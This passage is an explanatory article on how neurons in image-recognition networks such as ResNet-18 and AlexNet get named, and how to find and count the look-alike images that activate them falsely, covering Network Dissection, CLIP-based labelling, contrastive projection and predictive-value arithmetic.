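# Spurious visual features that activate neurons in image networks

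## What it means to name a neuron in an image network

An image-recognition network processes a photograph through a stack of layers to guess what it shows. Researchers who want to know how such a network works often name one of its internal outputs, called neurons, after the pictures that activate it most strongly, using names such as "dog" or "table lamp". *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes a neuron in a network called ResNet-18, neuron 465, that responds to the edge between a volleyball net and its background. It also seems to respond to grid-like textures, so anyone who had named it "volleyball net" would have to decide how to account for that response.

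### From pixels to one number

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network that takes in a photograph as a square of pixels, usually 224 by 224, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small square of weights, 7 pixels by 7 in this network. At each position of a filter on the image, the network multiplies every pixel value under the filter by the matching weight and adds the products, using the same weights at every position. It then rescales the results and sets negative ones to zero. The results form a coarser picture, called a channel, of where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the next layer work on all the channels from the previous layer, so one might combine a channel for vertical lines with a channel for horizontal lines and respond where lines cross.

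Deeper layers have more channels, but each channel's map is smaller. ResNet-18 starts with 64 channels and has 512 before its final scoring step, according to the layer table in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024). Neuron 465 must be one of those 512, since no earlier stage has more than 256. Each of the 512 channels is a map of only 7 by 7 positions.

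"Neuron" here means one channel (many papers write "unit"), and its activation is its output. Each channel outputs 49 numbers per image, one for each position, which Kondapaneni and colleagues average over height and width to get a single number. The average is convenient but doesn't show where in the image the channel was active. A channel with an activation of 9.8 at five positions and zero at the other 44 has the same average, 1.0, as a channel with an activation of 1.0 everywhere.

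Each position in a channel depends on a limited region of the photograph, its receptive field. The filter sizes determine the theoretical maximum size of this region, but the part that affects the activation is smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured that part in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. They took the images that activated a neuron most, covered each one with an 11-by-11 square of random pixels at about 5,000 different places, and recorded how much the activation changed each time. In the fourth convolutional layer, the theoretical field was 131 pixels wide and the measured one about 60. After the fifth layer, the figures were 195 and about 72, the latter roughly a third of the image's width. Most of a full photograph may therefore have little to do with a strong local response, which is a good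 reason to study neurons with patches, small crops of an image.

### Names from the strongest images

The oldest way to name a neuron is to run the network over a large collection of images, called the probe set, and look at the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers do this. Each worker saw the 60 image regions that most strongly activated one neuron and typed a word or phrase for what they had in common, which became the neuron's label. Workers then marked the images that did not fit the label and placed the label in one of six groups, ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit.

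Each neuron's precision score was the share of its 60 strongest images that fit its label. About 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%. For the other 40% or so, at least a quarter of the images did not fit a label that a person had written to describe them. Even the high scores are generous, because workers judged each label on the same 60 images that had suggested it. A perfect score doesn't show whether the label also fits the images that activate the neuron less strongly.

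### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) computed each neuron's label instead of asking crowd workers for it. They merged several existing image collections into one probe set, Broden. People had already marked the objects, parts and materials in these images pixel by pixel, while colour names were assigned automatically. Textures and scenes have one label for the whole image. Each neuron gets the label whose marked regions best match where it fires.

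The method first finds a threshold for each neuron, high enough that only 0.5% of its activations exceed it, counting every position in every image. It enlarges the neuron's coarse map to the size of the labelled image and marks every pixel at or above the threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set of pixels that people labelled with a concept, the score is intersection over union (IoU):

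$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

Both sums run over the whole probe set. A score of 1 would mean that the neuron fires on exactly the labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and kept only the highest-scoring label, even when several passed this threshold.

A small invented case shows how the arithmetic treats an error. Suppose the concept is "net" and the probe set has three photographs.

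| Photograph | Net pixels | Pixels where the neuron fires | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net, close up | 2,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 2,600 |
| Net, far away | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Tiled wall | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,500 | 900 | 4,600 |

The IoU is 900 / 4,600, or about 0.20, which is nearly five times the cut-off even though the neuron fires on more pixels of wall than of net. The IoU would fall to the cut-off of 0.04 only if the neuron fired on 18,900 pixels of wall, 21 times the number of net pixels it marks correctly.

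The score does not penalize some errors. Not every image in Broden has every type of label, so the sums for a concept include only images with at least one label of the same category. An object label such as "airplane" is therefore scored only on images with labelled objects. The neuron could also fire all over the texture photographs, which have no object labels, without lowering its score. This is a serious gap, because the score can miss neurons that confuse objects with textures.

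A low IoU also doesn't prove that a neuron is a bad detector. A neuron that fired on one tenth of the area of every aircraft and on nothing else would score 10%. The 2020 follow-up *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* uses a neuron with an IoU of 9.0% as its example of an airplane detector. IoU combines incomplete coverage and firing in the wrong place, which a hit rate and a false-alarm rate would measure separately.

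With those cautions, the published tables, hosted by MIT, are a useful record of the labels neurons get. In the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, 101 of 384 neurons passed the cut-off, and 57 of those got a texture label. The most common label was "grid", given to ten neurons with scores from 0.04 to 0.12. In the fifth layer, 99 of 256 neurons passed. Object labels outnumbered texture labels there, 51 to 36, but five neurons were still labelled "grid", with scores from 0.04 to 0.07. In a version of the network trained on both objects and scenes, eight of the 110 neurons that passed in the third layer were labelled "grid". Neurons that detect patterns such as grids are an ordinary part of these networks.

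It is less clear how much such a label reveals about an individual neuron. Bau and colleagues tested whether labels fit single neurons better than mixtures of neurons by replacing the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which the next layer can undo exactly, so the network would classify images just as well as before. The number of distinct labels fell by 80%, so nameable things line up with individual neurons far more often than with random mixtures.

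The label "grid" still appears after mixing, however. In MIT's table for a randomly rotated fourth layer, only 49 of 384 mixtures pass, but 22 of those are labeled "grid". Their scores reach 0.17, higher than the score of any real "grid" neuron in the third-layer table. The comparison is loose because the tables cover different layers, but a label that fits random mixtures so easily is weak evidence that a neuron is dedicated to grids. On their project page, Bau and colleagues call the interpretability observed so far "just a hint".

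### False by whose standard

Human annotators' names for neurons do not always match the labels from the Network Dissection algorithm. For one neuron in AlexNet's fourth layer, annotators wrote "windows" while the algorithm returned the texture "chequered". For another, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm returned "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues also asked raters whether the automatic labels described the neurons' top patches, using only neurons for which people had already agreed on a name. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth layer and 54% in the third. A second group of raters accepted 91% of the human labels in the fifth layer and 83% in the third.

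A false positive is an image that strongly activates a neuron without showing what the neuron's label names, so whether an image counts as one depends on the label somebody chose. If the "windows" neuron fires on a chessboard, the response is wrong under the human label but correct under the algorithm's. The label doesn't change what the neuron computes, which is a fixed function of the pixels. When Kondapaneni and colleagues write that neuron 465 "seems to mistake" grids for nets, the mistake is due as much to the label "net" as to the neuron.

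People use labels to predict what a neuron will do on images they have not looked at, so false positives are not a matter of taste. A label that predicts badly needs replacing, and the right replacement depends on which of four explanations accounts for the unexpected response.

The image may be a look-alike that shares a visible pattern with the labelled thing. On their project page, Bau and colleagues include a neuron from GoogLeNet, another image network of the period, among the airplane detectors, with an IoU of 0.144. They note in the paper that it fires on white ellipsoids as well as jets. A pale fuselage against the sky looks much like a white ellipsoid, and a label that described the shape would cover both.

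A co-occurring feature is something that often appears beside the labelled thing without resembling it, as a spider does beside a web. A neuron called "web" might respond to the spider, and would then fire on a spider crossing a bare wall. Kondapaneni and colleagues planted a feature of this kind on purpose. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise birds after adding a small pink square to 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. The trained network had an internal pattern that responded strongly to the square, which looks nothing like a duck. (The pattern was a weighted combination of neurons, so this shows what training can produce and not how often single neurons behave this way.)

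Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A label that describes only one visual pattern is incomplete for such a neuron, however precise the description. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions by letting features share them. The directions that represent features then need not align with single neurons. This sharing works because only a few features are active on any one input, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, treating superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

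A layer can contain both clean and polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of the image network InceptionV1, which is a reason for care with late-layer neurons like number 465. However, whether two things are "unrelated" is partly a judgement. Bau and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet neuron that fires on horses and dogs as a generalisation, presumably because both are four-legged animals with fur. Somebody who saw no common pattern would call the same neuron polysemantic. From what Kondapaneni and colleagues report, neuron 465 may also respond to volleyballs high in the air. That response would be even harder to classify, because a ball looks nothing like a net but often appears near one.

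Finally, the response may be an artefact of how the patches were made. Kondapaneni and colleagues cut each image into 64-by-64 patches and enlarged them to the network's input size, which for a 224-pixel input is a magnification of 3.5. Thin mesh becomes a lattice of thick, soft bars, and a crop from the middle of a window may lose the frame that identifies it as a window. The researchers argue that such patches are within the network's normal range because its training already included random crops. That addresses the general worry that enlarged crops are unfamiliar inputs, but not whether a particular texture would activate the neuron at its original size, inside its original photograph. Averaging also reduces the texture's effect in the full photograph, where it covers about four of the final map's 49 positions, compared with all 49 when it fills an enlarged patch. If the neuron responded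 equally strongly at each covered position and nowhere else, its average in the full photograph would be about a twelfth of its average in the patch.

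## Searching for look-alikes beyond the strongest images

A neuron's label comes from the images that activate it most strongly, so evidence against the label has to come from the rest of the probe set. Each of these remaining images either activates the neuron or doesn't, and either shows the labelled thing or doesn't. For a neuron labelled "net", the four combinations might look like this.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron stays quiet |
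|---|---|---|
| Net in the image | The photographs behind the label | Nets that the neuron misses |
| No net in the image | Tiled walls, fences, window grilles | Players on a court without a net, and most other photographs |

### Two opposite searches

One search starts from the look of a strong image and finds others that resemble it but leave the neuron quiet. Researchers call these contrastive examples. Suppose every strong image shows a spider on a web. If spiders on leaves and bare walls leave the neuron quiet, then a spider alone is not enough to fire it, and the label "spider" names a co-occurring feature. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give an exact rule for choosing the contrastive image $x^-$ that goes with a strong image $x^+$:

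$$x^- = \underset{x:\ a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(x^+, x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$ and $\mu$ is its mean over the probe set. The rule picks the image most similar to $x^+$ among those with below-average activation.

The opposite search starts from the activation. It goes through the images that fire the neuron and keeps the ones without the labelled thing:

$$x^{\text{false}} = \underset{x:\ \text{no net in } x}{\arg\max}\ a(x)$$

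This search finds look-alikes. For example, a tiled wall that activates the "net" neuron as strongly as a net does would rank near the top.

The contrastive search alone would miss that wall, because the condition $a(x) < \mu$ excludes every image that activates the neuron. For a volleyball-net neuron, the similar images that remain would probably show courts, players and balls. Comparing these with the strong images would correctly show that the net matters, making the label "net" seem better supported. But the comparison can't separate the net from its grid of thin lines, since both are present in the strong images and absent from the others. Contrastive examples tend to make a label more specific, while accounting for a look-alike requires a more general label.

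Searching for look-alikes requires deciding whether each image contains a net. Annotated probe sets usually include this label. For other images, a model that matches images to text can do the sorting, but it may also mistake a lattice fence for a net and discard the images the search is meant to find. Having a person look through a few hundred images that activate the neuron is slower but safer.

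### Labelling neurons with CLIP

Most of the automated work has gone into the contrastive search, which builds on labelling methods that use CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption more similar. The cosine of the angle between a word's embedding and a picture's embedding then measures how well the word fits the picture, with a value of 1 when the two point in the same direction.

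*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used this to label neurons without annotated images. The method computes the similarity between every probe image and every word in a vocabulary, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It records the neuron's average activation on each image, then picks the word that best fits the images with the highest activations. The version they recommend uses only the 100 images with the highest activations and gives lower scores to words that would fit any neuron's images.

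Oikarinen and Weng checked the method on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for a known class. Choosing among the 1,000 class names, it found the right one for 95% of the neurons. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, and for some of them the method seems to have named something that has the feature rather than the feature itself. It labelled one neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "zebra", but they think the neuron is probably just detecting stripes. First-layer filters cover only a few pixels at a time, so the neuron could hardly recognise an animal. The method labelled another first-layer neuron "underwater" when "blue" was closer, and human annotators made the same mistake.

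*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes SemanticLens, a method that crops each strong image to the part that matters for the neuron and averages the CLIP embeddings of the crops. The neuron gets the label whose embedding is closest to that average. About 30 images were enough for a stable result on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train many of these networks. Averaging cancels out backgrounds that vary from image to image, but not a spider that appears in nearly all of them.

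### FALCON and the words to discard

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive examples to neuron labelling with a method called FALCON. It crops the images that activate the target neuron most strongly, finds the five best-fitting captions for each crop in a very large caption collection, and scores the words in those captions. It then looks for images on which the target neuron's activation is below its mean, but the other neurons in the layer show nearly the same pattern as on the strong images, with a similarity of at least 0.7. FALCON captions these images too, and removes the words in their captions from the list of scored words.

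One neuron responded to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). Both also described images that activated the neuron only weakly, so FALCON dropped them and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". A method that reported only the highest-scoring word would have labeled the neuron "white".

In a study of 115 features, raters picked FALCON's words as the best description 86% of the time, against 13% for MILAN, a captioning method, and 0.1% for Network Dissection. The raters saw images that activated the feature strongly beside images that activated it weakly, and chose the words that fit only the first group. FALCON selects its words by the same criterion, so the result shows that it successfully deletes words that also fit the second group, but is weaker evidence of what the neurons respond to.

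FALCON also leaves most neurons without a label, because it requires more than ten images above a high activation threshold and only about 20% of features met that condition. For the rest, Kalibhat and colleagues used groups of neurons that fire together. Deleting words outright is also crude, because it removes partly right words along with the wrong ones.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani and colleagues kept the quiet images but replaced the deletion of words with a subtraction between embeddings. They start from a neuron's 30 strongest images and pair each with its contrastive image, using the rule above with CLIP as the measure of similarity. Write $\phi^+$ for the CLIP embedding of the strong image and $\phi^-$ for that of its contrastive partner, both scaled to length 1. The adjusted embedding is

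$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\, \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

The inner product $\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle$ measures how far the strong image's vector points in the direction of the contrastive image's vector. The formula removes a fraction $\gamma$ of that overlap, from none at $\gamma = 0$ to all of it at $\gamma = 1$.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect, although real CLIP embeddings have hundreds. Suppose the first number stands for "web" and the second for "spider". A strong image with both might be (0.8, 0.6), and a contrastive image of a spider alone would be (0, 1). Their inner product is 0.6. At full strength, the formula subtracts 0.6 × (0, 1) and leaves (0.8, 0). At half strength, it leaves (0.8, 0.3).

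In this example, the two candidate labels are "spider web", with the embedding (1, 0), and "garden spider", with (0.6, 0.8). The embeddings overlap because pictures of garden spiders often include a web. A label's score is the inner product of its embedding with the image embedding.

| Embedding | Score of "spider web" | Score of "garden spider" |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
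| Half strength (0.8, 0.3) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Full strength (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The unadjusted image gives the wrong answer, and even the weaker subtraction corrects it. For a real neuron the method adds up the adjusted embeddings of all 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and scores each label $t$ against the sum:

$$s(t) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{30} a(x_k^+)\, v_k,\ \phi(t) \Big\rangle$$

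The neuron gets the label with the highest score.

Images that activate a neuron only weakly can also help generate candidate concepts. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model two grids of nine images each, one strong and one contrastive, and asked for three concepts present in the first grid and absent from the second. Across 200 units, the model gave 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when it saw only the strong images.

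### How much the projection helps

The main experiment covered 200 units in each of four models: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active components out of many. Both SAEs used activations from a layer of CLIP. One allows only a fixed number of components to be active at once, and the other penalizes activity in general. The researchers chose the units with the highest average activation, which excluded units that seldom fire.

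Bouanani and colleagues' main test needs no human judgement. *CoSy* (2024) proposed an earlier form of it, in which an image generator drew pictures from a neuron's label and the neuron's response to them was measured. Bouanani and colleagues divided the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures by its highest activation on the probe set. A result of 100% would mean that the pictures activate the neuron as strongly, on average, as the real photograph that activates it most.

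They compared the projection with CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and the method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its activations on all the probe images. The results below are for the projection at full strength, with labels from a fixed list of ImageNet class names.

| Model | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations | Projection |
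|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.3% | 36.2% | 34.6% | 37.1% |
| SAE, fixed number active | 50.4% | 53.2% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| SAE, activity penalty | 29.0% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 34.7% |

Mean activation, averaged over the models and three label lists, was 14.02% higher in relative terms than with SemanticLens and 6.00% higher than with CLIP-Dissect. In absolute terms, the lead over CLIP-Dissect in the table ranges from about one percentage point on ResNet-101 to four on the first SAE.

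The subtraction helps little unless it is done pair by pair. When the researchers instead subtracted the average of the contrastive embeddings from the average of the strong ones, ResNet-50 scored 28.4%, hardly better than SemanticLens without contrastive images.

The projection had no lead on two other measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. With the fixed list, the projection and Linear Explanations tied at 0.87, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.84 and SemanticLens at 0.81. The second is the correlation, over real photographs, between the neuron's activation and another model's estimate of how well the label fits. Linear Explanations came first with 0.276, and the projection scored 0.242. This is unsurprising because Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, while the projection is built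 from the top 30. No single score is conclusive, because *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that most such measures fail at least one of two basic sanity checks.

The first two tests could easily miss a look-alike. If a neuron that responds to grids is labelled "net", generated images of nets will activate it, and few random photographs will contain a grid prominent enough to activate it as strongly. High scores on these tests are therefore evidence that the labelled thing activates the neuron, but only weak evidence that little else does.

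### The spider, the elephant and the skin lesion

The clearest success is component 17170 of the first SAE. Nearly all its strongest images show a spider on a web, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Images generated from those labels barely activated it. The contrastive images showed spiders and insects without webs, and the projection changed the label to "spider web". Images generated from the new label activated the component strongly. The fifth-strongest image was also a clue, because it showed a web with no spider, but one image in a set of 30 is easy to overlook and has little effect on an average.

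This result corrects an error caused by a co-occurring feature. It doesn't show whether the component would also fire on lace or cracked glass, because the search excludes every image that activates the component.

In another case, SemanticLens had labeled a ResNet-50 neuron "resort area" and Linear Explanations had labeled it "palm". The projection gave "thatch palm", a kind of tree often found at resorts.

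The same subtraction can remove too much. Component 28879 of the first SAE responds to elephants, and methods that used only strongly activating images labelled it correctly. Its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With the subtraction at half strength, the method recovered "African elephant".

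Bouanani and colleagues ran into the problem on a larger scale with close-up photographs of skin lesions. They studied 64 components of an SAE trained on a medical version of CLIP, using 16 pairs for each component. When the choice was among eight diagnoses, the full-strength projection reached a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens and 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. Half strength raised the correlation to 0.17, which was still below both.

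The geometry explains why, since the strong and contrastive lesion images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full projection leaves an embedding of length √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28. Projection therefore removes most of the information about the image, and what remains may be largely accidental differences between two photographs. The half-strength version led only after GPT-5.2 had supplied more specific labels from both sets of images. It then scored 0.25, against 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect, a difference of about one standard error.

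There is no rule yet for choosing the strength in advance. On ResNet-50, the score rose steadily up to full strength, but on the lesions with the richer labels, it peaked at half strength. A cautious user can run the method at several strengths and distrust any label that changes abruptly between them.

### Further down the activation range

The simplest way to find look-alikes is to examine images that activate the neuron less strongly than the top few do. In an appendix to *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for their most interpretable neurons. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but by the top 1%, many images were only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours continued to fit better than labels for objects.

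Part of that drift occurs because each class has few images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. The top 1% is 500 images, so even for a perfect zebra detector, 450 of them would come from other classes. Whether those images are evidence against the label depends on how strongly they activate the neuron, and activations close to zero are not.

Sampling by activation is therefore better than sampling by rank. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) split the range from zero to each neuron's maximum into eight equal bands and recorded which classes appeared in each. Neuron 136, in the last block of a ResNet-50, fired on snow and skiing in the upper bands and on dog-like animals in the lower ones. Methods that used only the strongest images missed the dogs. Sled dogs may link the two, or the neuron may be polysemantic. Neuron 140 responded to birds throughout the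 range, but to different kinds at different levels.

Activations in the lower bands also affect the network's performance. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in the ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 100 strongest images, 0.2% of the total, accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's effect. An average image in that group had over seven times the effect of an average image overall. The strongest images therefore deserve extra attention, but examining only them leaves out more than 98% of the effect.

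For a "net" neuron, this suggests drawing perhaps 20 images from each band and setting aside those that contain a net. If tiled walls and fences keep appearing among the rest and activate the neuron half as strongly as a real net, the label is doubtful, even if the 30 strongest images all show nets.

### Changing the probe set

No sampling scheme can find a look-alike that the probe set doesn't contain. Every neuron has a strongest image in any collection, even one without the thing it was trained to detect. When Oikarinen and Weng ran a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with no birds, the output neurons for two species of heron responded most strongly to images of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP-Dissect still named both species correctly, but it got only 22 of the network's 59 bird neurons right using CIFAR-100.

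The heron test amounts to a search for look-alikes, because any image it returns from a probe set without birds is a false positive. Whether the dolphins are serious errors depends on how strongly they activate the neuron compared with real herons, since even the top image in such a set may barely activate it.

A neuron can also get different labels from two ordinary image collections. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) applied Network Dissection to the same network with two annotated probe sets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly on both, 69 received very different labels. Polysemanticity can explain few of these cases, since only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 for both labels. For most of the others, the label depended on which images the probe set contained.

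Someone checking a neuron's "net" label should also test the neuron on pictures that resemble nets, such as tiles, fences, woven baskets and graph paper. Broden has texture photographs that can be used for this.

An image generator can produce images that the collections lack. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated pictures for each proposed label and counted how many activated the neuron above its top-1% threshold on the probe set. Neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 had two proposed labels based on its strong images, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron exceeded the threshold on 26% of the beard pictures and 98% of the coat pictures.

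The method's labels for neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 averaged 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison favors the method because the method discards labels that score below the initial average and averages only the rest. Without the verification step, its average was 73%.

Ji and colleagues' version of the test has the same blind spot as the contrastive search. Its prompts come from the proposed label, so a neuron labeled "net" is tested only on images of nets. Adding prompts for a tiled wall or a chain-link fence would make it a search for look-alikes, as long as someone checks that the images generated from them contain no nets.

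## Counting how often the label is wrong

A search for look-alikes may turn up a tiled wall that activates a "net" neuron, but one example doesn't show how often the label would mislead someone. Measuring that requires choosing a threshold, treating every activation above it as the neuron firing, and counting how many of those firings are for images without a net.

### Three rates

The hit rate is how often the neuron fires on images with a net, and the false-alarm rate is how often it fires on images without one. The positive predictive value is the share of images with a net among those on which the neuron fires. Anyone who sees the neuron fire and concludes that the image shows a net is relying on the positive predictive value.

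Suppose a probe set has 100,000 photographs, and 1,000 of them (1%) show a net. The invented figures below compare a loose threshold with a strict one.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Nets that fire the neuron | 900 | 600 |
| Other images that fire it | 4,950 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 900 / 5,850 = 15% | 600 / 1,095 = 55% |

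At the loose threshold, 85% of the images that fire the neuron contain no net, even though the first two rates look good. Nets are so rare that the 5% of images without nets that fire the neuron outnumber the 90% of images with nets that do by more than five to one. The strict threshold misses 40% of the nets, but its predictive value is over three times as high.

The share of images that show the labelled thing is called the base rate. With $p$ for the base rate, $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the predictive value is

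$$\text{PPV} = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the neuron fires, the odds that a photograph shows a net are 1 to 99. Firing multiplies them by $h/f$, which is 18 at the loose threshold and 120 at the strict one, giving odds of 18 to 99 and 120 to 99. If half the photographs showed nets, the loose threshold would have a predictive value of 95% without any change in the neuron. A predictive value measured on a balanced test set therefore doesn't apply to ordinary photographs.

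The overall false-alarm rate can also be low when the neuron fires on most images of a rare look-alike. Suppose 500 of the 99,000 photographs without a net show a grid, and at the strict threshold the neuron fires on 400 of these and on 95 of the others. The false-alarm rate is still 0.5%, but the neuron fires on 80% of grids and only 60% of nets. Anyone checking a "net" label should therefore calculate a separate false-alarm rate for tiles, fences and similar patterns.

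### "Precision" and "recall"

Many papers call these rates "precision" and "recall", but they differ on which rate gets which name, depending on whether they use the neuron to predict the label or the label to predict the neuron.

| Quantity | Neuron predicts label | Label predicts neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | Precision | Recall |
| Hit rate | Recall | Precision |

Zhou and colleagues' precision score follows the first convention. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses the second and calls the same quantity recall. A claim of "high recall" could therefore mean that the neuron fires on nearly all images of nets, or that nearly all the images that fire it show nets, and only the formula shows which is meant.

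The term "false-alarm rate" has a similar problem. Some papers use it for the share of a neuron's firings that are wrong, which is one minus the predictive value. At the loose threshold above, that share is 85%, while the false-alarm rate is 5%.

### Recounting the object detectors

Zhou and colleagues had called a neuron an object detector if its label fit more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues checked such neurons against a whole image collection. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers.

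One of these neurons, number 1199 in layer fc6, passes the 75% test easily, since 59 of its 60 most activating images show monarch butterflies. But the collection had 1,241 monarch images, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images has a hit rate of 5%. Monarch images produced activations across the neuron's whole range, and 72 of them didn't activate it at all.

A lower threshold includes more monarch images, but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The best value for this neuron was high, at 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs.

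The two figures are compatible because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the collection. Since 72 monarchs had an activation of zero, the hit rate can't exceed 94%, so an informedness of 0.82 puts the false-alarm rate at 12% or less. At 12%, the neuron would fire for about 86,000 of the other 720,000 images and at most 1,169 monarchs, so about 99% of the images it fired for would not show monarchs. The neuron is therefore nearly useless for picking out monarchs, even though it responds to them far more often than to other images. The paper calls the share of firing images that are wrong the false-alarm rate, although its methods section defines the term as the share of non-monarchs above the threshold.

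A stricter test measured the share of a class's images that activated a neuron more than any image from outside the class. The highest score in the network was 8%, again for a monarch neuron. Fourteen neurons in the last hidden layer had more than 90% of their strongest images in one class, so judging neurons by their strongest images makes them look much more selective than this test does.

A score based on averages can flatter a neuron too. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity compares a neuron's mean activation on one class, $\mu_A$, with its mean on everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

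$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

One neuron scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%. When a neuron is inactive on most images, a few strong responses to one class are enough to give that class a high score, because the neuron's mean activation on the other classes is close to zero.

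Gale and colleagues then tested 49 neurons that Network Dissection, the pixel-matching method, had labelled "bus" in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Their test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed a school bus, trolleybus or minibus. The table shows four of the neurons.

| Network and training | IoU for "bus" | Buses with activation above zero | Other images with activation above zero | Buses among the 100 strongest |
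|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.08 | 100% | 83.4% | 58 |

The third neuron had the highest IoU for "bus" in its network, but none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly showed a bus. About a third of the 25 "bus" neurons in that network also had no buses in their top 100 images.

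Zero is a very low threshold, so a neuron with a high false-alarm rate in the table could still be a useful detector at a higher one. If the threshold for the VGG-16 neuron admits only the 100 images that activate it most strongly, its predictive value is 53%, about 177 times the base rate of 0.3%. Its hit rate at that threshold is 18% (53 of 300). The neuron's activation is informative about buses, but no threshold detects most of them while keeping false alarms to half of the admitted images or fewer.

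The counts somewhat overstate the neurons' errors. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. Gale and colleagues accept that "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a reasonable minimum might be a threshold that gives more hits than either misses or false alarms. The invented net neuron meets that standard at its strict threshold. A monarch neuron that caught half the monarchs would need a false-alarm rate below 0.09% to meet it, which is a difficult standard for one neuron in a hidden layer. All three networks are early ones, so these results can't be read as measurements of newer models.

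### Labels from concept induction

A group at Kansas State University has published hit rates and false-alarm rates for many individual neurons. Its method, concept induction, uses formal logic to find a description that fits one set of examples and not another. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used it to label the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2. They had trained this network, a relative of ResNet-18, to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways.

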